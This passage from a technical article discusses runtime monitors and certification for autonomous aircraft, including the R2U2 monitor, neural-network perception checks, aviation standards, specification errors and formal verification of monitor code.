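The network clearly worked better within its limits. The size of the improvement depends partly on how many flights the team chose to make outside them, so the right-hand column is more informative. Even there, the network missed 13% of the mannequins, and a monitor that checks only height, speed and tilt would raise no alarm about any of them. These misses are the dangerous errors because, as Torens and colleagues explain, the aircraft lands anyway, whereas a false detection need only send it to another pad. The aircraft can hover and look several times, but this helps only if the network doesn't keep missing the same person.

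The team also checked the images themselves. On the last flight, they stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the picture. Brightness, saturation and entropy (a measure of contrast) barely changed, but the share of pixels that the software counted as edges was at most 0.01 with the tape, compared with at least 0.1 in normal images from within the limits. A simple threshold could therefore catch this fault if engineers had thought to measure edges.

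To check the network's output, Schirmer compared it with lidar data. The network processed about three images per second and sent the monitor a box around each person it detected. The monitor then checked whether conventional software had found an object in the lidar data within the last 200 milliseconds that fitted inside the box. If not, the monitor rejected the detection. Schirmer gives examples of correct detections that the monitor accepted and a false one that it rejected, but no error rates.

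This check starts only when the network reports a person, so it can reduce false alarms but cannot catch the more dangerous error of missing someone. Engineers could reverse the check and raise an alarm whenever the lidar detects an object on the pad that the network has not reported. The lidar software cannot tell a person from a crate, but an aircraft should not land on either, so the monitor can check that the pad is clear without recognizing people.

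The flight path was easier to monitor. The monitor checked that the drone stayed within 10 metres of its planned route and came within 5 metres of each waypoint in time. The drone kept to the route, but the monitor reported that the drone reached one waypoint late and never came close enough to the last. The monitors were not connected to the autopilot in these tests, so the tests show that the monitors could detect problems, but not that the aircraft would have recovered.

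### Proofs and statistics as alternatives

Compositional verification can provide a proof that covers more than one flight. In the approach of Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues, engineers leave the network out of the model and calculate which sequences of network outputs would keep the rest of the system safe. For an aircraft on a runway, they might find that one bad estimate is harmless but three in a row could take the aircraft off the edge. Any network that produces only safe sequences is then safe in that system, however it works inside. Engineers then know how good the network has to be, which they would otherwise have to guess.

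Someone still has to show that the real network meets the condition. If the condition refers to the aircraft's true position, the runway problem arises again. If it refers only to the network's outputs, a monitor can check it on board like any other assumption behind a proof. The result then depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft moves.

Statistical methods address perception more directly than limits on altitude or separation, which cannot provide a probabilistic bound on a network's error. Conformal prediction, for example, provides one without assuming anything about how the network works internally. Suppose engineers run a network on 99 images for which they know the right answer, and rank its errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 1.5 metres, the error on the next image will be at most 1.5 metres with a probability of at least 90/(99 + 1), or 90%.

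The guarantee holds only if the new image comes from the same conditions as the other 99. It is also an average, so the 10% of errors it allows could all occur in fog. Monitors can help by checking whether conditions have changed. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) write that different communities have developed such methods independently. They sort monitors into three types, including those that check operating conditions and those that look for data unlike the training data, and apply the scheme to vision-based landing. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes monitors that are also trained, in this case to predict when a system is about to leave its safe operating conditions. Engineers then don't have to write the limits by hand, but they have a second learned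 component to verify.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) combines statistics with R2U2. Rozier was not an author. Two neural networks estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its heading from a camera on the wing, and a controller uses the estimates to steer. The statistical tool SYSAI runs the system in a flight simulator, where each run takes about three minutes, and concentrates on conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. Engineers then express the boundary as formulas for R2U2.

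SYSAI analysed a network that engineers had trained on images from 9 am. The network did well in the morning and better around noon, but its success rate dropped after 2 pm, when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. R2U2 therefore allows the system to operate only between 9 am and 2:30 pm, a rule it can enforce using only a clock.

The tool also showed that one network performed better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the lens, while the other was less sensitive to dirt. R2U2 can switch between them and use a conventional fallback if neither is good enough. This extends the ASTM design, which switches only to assured functions. The evidence that the second network is safe in those conditions comes from simulation, so its reliability depends on how accurately the simulator models shadows and dirt.

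He and Schumann acknowledge that the monitor cannot access the aircraft's true position. Under one of their rules, an aircraft near the right-hand edge of the runway must not keep heading further right for more than 10 seconds, but both the distance and the heading come from the network. If the network wrongly reports that the aircraft is in the middle, the rule holds even as the aircraft rolls onto the grass. Other rules use the navigation system, for example to check the starting position, but He and Schumann do not treat its readings as verified either.

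## What certification would require of the specifications and the monitor

Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's finding that a system complies with the applicable regulations, and they stress that it is a legal judgement rather than a scientific one. Regulators rely on standards, in which panels of experts explain how a developer can show compliance. Three standards from the US body RTCA matter most for an on-board monitor:

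- DO-178C covers airborne software. Developers assign the software a level from A to E according to how much harm its failure could do. At the higher levels they must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and test the code more thoroughly.
- DO-333 is the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C. It explains how a mathematical proof can replace some reviews and tests, provided that the developer justifies the method and its assumptions.
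- DO-254 applies similar discipline to the design of electronic hardware, including FPGAs.

Which certification standard applies depends on whether R2U2 runs as software or on an FPGA. The amount of evidence required depends on how its verdicts are used. If the monitor only records them for engineers to read later, a wrong verdict does little harm. If a verdict can release a parachute, a false alarm could bring down a healthy aircraft, so the developers would need much stronger evidence.

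### "Flight-certifiable" and certified

Rozier and Schumann link what they call "flight-certifiability" to these standards. Altering safety-critical components can make it hard to keep an aircraft certified, which is why the Swift's connection is read-only. R2U2 can take its data from the bus or from shared memory, so engineers do not have to add code to the software it monitors.

This protects the approval of the existing systems but does not show that the monitor is correct. "Certifiable" describes a design that could meet the rules, whereas "certified" means an independent body has examined and approved the system. Rozier and her colleagues do not report that any regulator has certified an R2U2 installation. In 2017 Rozier and Schumann called both the hardware and software versions research prototypes and said nobody had extensively validated them for all possible configurations.

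Monitors have a more immediate role under European drone rules. In the "specific" category of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the evidence an operator must supply depends on the risk of the operation, including how many people live below and how busy the airspace is. Schirmer and colleagues point out that a monitor can check during flight whether the drone still meets the conditions of its permit, such as staying inside a given airspace. This is a good use of monitoring because the permit already states the limits, often in terms a program can measure.

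### Requirements for a system that replaces a pilot

Most standards say little about autonomy, and many assume a trained person at the controls. Fisher and colleagues propose dividing an autonomous system's decisions into three layers:

- Reactions are fast responses to the surroundings, such as an autopilot's corrections.
- Rules govern normal operation, like the rules of the air.
- Principles guide the system when no rule fits or when it should break one. Pilots call this airmanship.

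They place R2U2 mainly in the rules layer, and also in the reactions layer if it has a model of the system to run alongside. The principles layer is harder. In one of their examples, an uncrewed aircraft is about to crash and can either enter a prohibited but unpopulated area or come down among people. It should tell air traffic control and enter the prohibited area. A monitor with a simple rule would report a violation:

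□(not in prohibited area)

If the monitor could also override the controls, it might force the aircraft towards the people. Engineers can write the exception into the rule:

□(in prohibited area → emergency ∧ controllers informed)

This works for exceptions someone has foreseen. For the rest, Fisher and colleagues mention research on "ethical governors", which assess a system's options during operation.

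They suggest using the way humans earn a licence as a starting point for finding the requirements. The practical skills required of a pilot become tests in simulation. A written exam is harder to adapt, because software could memorise every answer without being able to apply any of them. Assessors would instead need scenarios in which the system has to use the knowledge, or a proof that it always does. An autopilot that works only at cruising altitude doesn't have to meet the requirements for landing.

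Engineers also have to write down what examiners take for granted. A pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts. For software, this could become a rule that the takeoff run must not begin until the seat-belt sign has been on for, say, two minutes. Other abilities are much harder to turn into rules. Fisher and colleagues describe a pilot who, when an engine explosion set off many seemingly unrelated alerts, realised what had happened and landed safely.

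Under the proposal, regulators would state four things: the rules a system must obey, the overall results it should achieve, the outcomes it must never cause, and how much work it must handle. The prohibitions would include some too obvious to mention to a person, such as never instructing two aircraft to collide. The workload requirement might set a minimum level of traffic the system must handle. Regulators would also have to break these requirements down for each part of the system, and may need separate standards for software that replaces people.

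These requests are sensible, and a monitor could check many of the answers directly. They also move some of the hardest work from engineers to regulators, who would have to agree on priorities they now leave to a pilot's judgement.

### Guidance on machine learning

EASA published its first guidance on certifying machine learning in 2021. Schirmer and colleagues explain that it adds risk mitigation to safety assessment, assurance of the learning process and explainability, because those three cannot remove all doubt. Risk mitigation includes monitoring a component's inputs and outputs for unsafe actions. The second edition, in March 2024, extended the guidance from systems that assist people to systems that work in a team with them. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on a formal proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation.

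The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing during operation, so evidence gathered before deployment may go out of date.

Neither agency's guidance treats a monitor as a substitute for the other evidence. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, still lists safety assurance as one of the field's two most critical gaps, along with a shortage of people with the right skills.

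### The cost of writing specifications

A certifier who accepts a monitor's verdicts must also accept the formulas behind them. Rozier calls specification "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems, and supports this with figures from the two air traffic control studies. In the first, people spent over 100 hours preparing the model and requirements, and the model checker ran for less than 10 hours. In the second, they spent over 1,000 hours preparing 1,620 checks that took about five minutes each, or 135 machine-hours.

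Rozier's comparison is weaker for the second study as a whole. She says that validation and fault analysis took several hours per check but "still far less time than specification", and she puts all the preparation at over 2,000 person-hours. At even two hours each, the 1,620 checks would take 3,240 machine-hours. People were probably still the bottleneck, since computers can run many checks at once and few engineers can write the inputs.

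The figures also include the work of building models. An ordinary monitor does not need a model of the whole system, so the figures don't show how much work it takes to write a monitor's formulas. They do suggest that reusing a model saves work. In the second study, the main checks took roughly 40 minutes of human preparation per design because one adjustable model generated all the designs.

Rozier draws on NASA projects to explain why the work is slow. Some critical systems never had a formal set of requirements, and others got one only at the testing stage. A single sentence in a document may describe how a system works, how it should behave and why it satisfies the rules. Software can extract specifications from existing code, but a mistake in the code then becomes part of the specification. This method also doesn't help with a new design that has no code yet.

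Schirmer, Rozier and their co-authors concede that formal languages add difficulties. Most of the tools are academic, and the languages keep changing. Engineers rarely learn them in their degrees. A company may already have hand-written monitoring code that a regulator has approved, and replacing it costs money. No single language covers every kind of requirement.

Suppose an aircraft's average altitude over one second should change by no more than five metres from one second to the next. MLTL works with true-or-false signals, so another program has to calculate the averages, check the change, and pass on only true or false. The MLTL formula is then very short, but a certifier also has to check the other program, which contains most of the requirement. RTLola, a language developed by some of Rozier's co-authors, can express the calculation directly. It can also create a new check for every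 waypoint added in flight, but then nobody can say in advance how much memory the monitor will need.

Schirmer and colleagues still favour formal languages, partly because an operator such as "always" closely matches the wording of a requirement. This makes it easier to trace a formula back to its requirement, as certification demands. Their comparison also suggests that formal specifications are easier to read. A climb rule takes one line in MLTL but about 40 lines of hand-written code, with a separate timer that could introduce errors.

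### Contradictory, vacuous and unrealizable requirements

Two of Rozier and Schumann's example requirements show how easily a specification can contain a mistake. The takeoff rule allows 40 seconds to reach 600 feet, which from the ground requires a climb of 900 feet per minute. Another rule limits the climb to 150 feet per minute, at which the aircraft would gain only 100 feet in that time. Read literally, with altitude measured from the runway, the two rules guarantee a violation on every takeoff. Rozier and Schumann present them as separate illustrations, though, and there may be an innocent explanation, such as a misprinted unit or an altitude measured from sea level at a high airfield.

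Rozier describes several automatic checks for such problems. The two rules pass the simplest check, satisfiability, because both are true on a flight where the takeoff command never comes. A basic checker also treats "altitude at least 600 feet" and "climb rate at most 150" as unrelated unless someone adds a formula linking them.

A vacuity check looks for parts of a requirement that don't affect the result. Suppose the engineers add the missing link and check the rules against a model that satisfies the climb limit. The takeoff rule can hold in that model only if no takeoff command is ever given, so the 600-foot condition has no effect. The check reports this so that an engineer can investigate.

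Realizability is a stronger test of whether some system could meet the requirements whatever its surroundings do. Here the requirements fail once the link between climb rate and altitude is included, because the operator decides when to send the takeoff command and no aircraft can both respond in time and stay within the climb limit. The drawback is that the time needed for the test grows, in the worst case, doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas. Rozier points to faster tools for restricted classes of formula.

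Another check is coverage, which is whether the requirements address all of a system's behaviour. Researchers define "all" in several ways, so requirements that do well under one definition may have gaps under another.

A set of requirements can pass every check and still differ from what the engineers meant. One cause is that similar languages give the same symbol different meanings. Kosaian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL*, point out such a difference for p U[5,10] q. In MLTL, p has to hold only from step 5 until q becomes true, while in a closely related logic it has to hold from step 0. An engineer who knows the other logic could write an MLTL formula that doesn't require p to hold during the first five steps, even though they meant it to.

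Tools can make a formula's meaning easier to see. WEST turns an MLTL formula into patterns that describe every behaviour satisfying it. For "p at this step or the next", the patterns are "p now, anything next" and "anything now, p next". *R2U2 Playground* (Aurandt, Rozier and Jones, 2025) describes another tool, which lets engineers move forwards and backwards through a recording and watch the verdicts change. The paper reports interest from NASA and Collins Aerospace, but not whether engineers who use the tool make fewer mistakes.

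A study of students learning Alloy, another formal language, gives some reason for caution. Alcino Cunha presented it at a September 2025 seminar that Chechik, Kang and colleagues describe in *Specification Engineering*. The students received various hints, including pictures of behaviour that their formulas got wrong. Only showing the exact location of an error improved their immediate performance, and none of the hints improved what they remembered later.

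### Language models as specification writers

Language models could reduce the hours people spend writing formulas. At the same seminar, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed presented preliminary results comparing how people and AI agents turned informal needs into increasingly formal designs for adaptable search-and-rescue drones. The agents produced documents with correct syntax, but they settled details too early, lost context and changed the meaning of terms along the way. Castillo-Effen called these documents "specifictions" because they looked like specifications but could not be used as specifications.

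AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so those results are weak evidence of how often current agents make such mistakes. Chechik and colleagues raise a more lasting problem, which is that a language model does not guarantee correct output. A formula can be well formed, satisfiable and realizable and still set a limit of 400 seconds where the engineer wanted 40. No one can detect this error from the formula alone, so someone has to compare it with what the engineer intended.

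Models can also help with that comparison by drafting a formula and listing flights that satisfy it and flights that violate it. An engineer could then decide whether each flight is acceptable, which is much faster than learning the notation and writing every formula by hand. Review would then replace writing as the slowest step, and a certifier would still need to know who checked each requirement and against what.

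### Proving that the monitor is correct

A correct formula doesn't help if the monitor evaluates it wrongly. In 2025, Aurandt and colleagues rewrote R2U2's software from C into Rust, a programming language whose safe form prevents memory errors that C allows, such as reading past the end of an array. They also wrote proofs by hand for all the logical and temporal operators that the new version implements directly.

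The proofs exposed errors in how R2U2 reads and writes its queues. The team had published those algorithms without a formal proof. Under the original algorithm, a single-slot queue always appeared empty, so the monitor could never read the verdict in it. Later releases fixed some of the errors and masked others with the two extra slots. Testing had not removed the underlying fault, which is a good argument for the proofs.

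The team also found unnecessary delays in the old algorithm. For example, the rule "keep radio contact until touchdown" is satisfied if the aircraft has touched down at the first step, whatever the radio signal shows. The old algorithm waited for both signals before reporting this, but the new one reports as soon as the touchdown signal determines the result.

A hand proof shows that an algorithm is right, but a programmer can still implement it incorrectly. Aurandt and colleagues therefore wrote 487 lines of contracts, which state what must be true before and after each operation. The verification tool Verus confirmed that the code for 25 operators satisfies them. It also found places where a calculation could exceed the largest number the computer can store. By default, Rust's release builds let such a number wrap round, so a very high reading could turn into a low one and pass a safety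 check. In the new version, the number stops at its maximum and a flag warns the rest of the system.

The new version was also faster and smaller than the previous release when the team compared them on four sets of requirements, including those for the CySat-I satellite and the sounding rocket.

| Measure | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Time per step (95% of steps take no longer than this) | 1.5 to 10.5 times |
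| Memory for queues | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Memory for instructions | 2 to 2.7 times |

Most of the gain in speed comes from needing fewer instructions. The operator "release", for example, used to take four and now takes one.

Verus did not support decimal numbers or modulo operations, which give the remainder after a division, so it could not check code that relied on them. In the published algorithm, the queues use modulo operations to return from the last slot to the first, so the unchecked code may include some of the code where the earlier errors occurred. Verus also did not cover the compiler that translates an engineer's formulas into R2U2's instructions. The team tested the MLTL operators exhaustively within a set strategy, which is useful evidence but weaker than a proof.

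Kosaian and colleagues, including Rozier, checked the language itself by defining MLTL in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (software that checks each step of a proof). They then verified an algorithm called formula progression, which works out what remains of a requirement after each time step. For example, if an aircraft must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds and is still too low one second later, the remaining requirement is to reach 600 feet within 39 seconds. They found and fixed several errors in the earlier hand-written proofs. R2U2's hand-written proofs could contain similar mistakes, and Aurandt and colleagues hope eventually to move those proofs into a proof assistant.

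Wang, Kosaian and Rozier (2025), in *Formally Verifying a Transformation from MLTL Formulas to Regular Expressions*, did the same for the algorithm behind WEST, in about 7,400 lines. They generated a new program from the verified algorithm and used it to test the existing tool, so an engineer can have more confidence that the patterns WEST displays match the formula. But these results do not verify the code that runs on an aircraft.

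R2U2 has an advantage for certification because it loads its formulas as data. Engineers could verify its program once, although they would still have to check each new set of formulas and its translation. Some other tools generate a new monitor for each set of requirements, so engineers have to verify the generated code each time.

All these proofs take the monitor's input signals as given. If an altimeter sticks at 600 feet or a technician connects the wrong sensor, a correct monitor will report that the takeoff rule holds while the aircraft is still on the runway. The proofs also do not show that 40 seconds is the right limit, or that the aircraft can recover after a violation.

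Rozier and Schumann suggest running R2U2 in both hardware and software on the same aircraft, since the two are unlikely to fail in the same way. If their verdicts differed, that would reveal a fault in one of them. But if both use the same wrong formula or read the same stuck altimeter, both will give the same wrong verdict.
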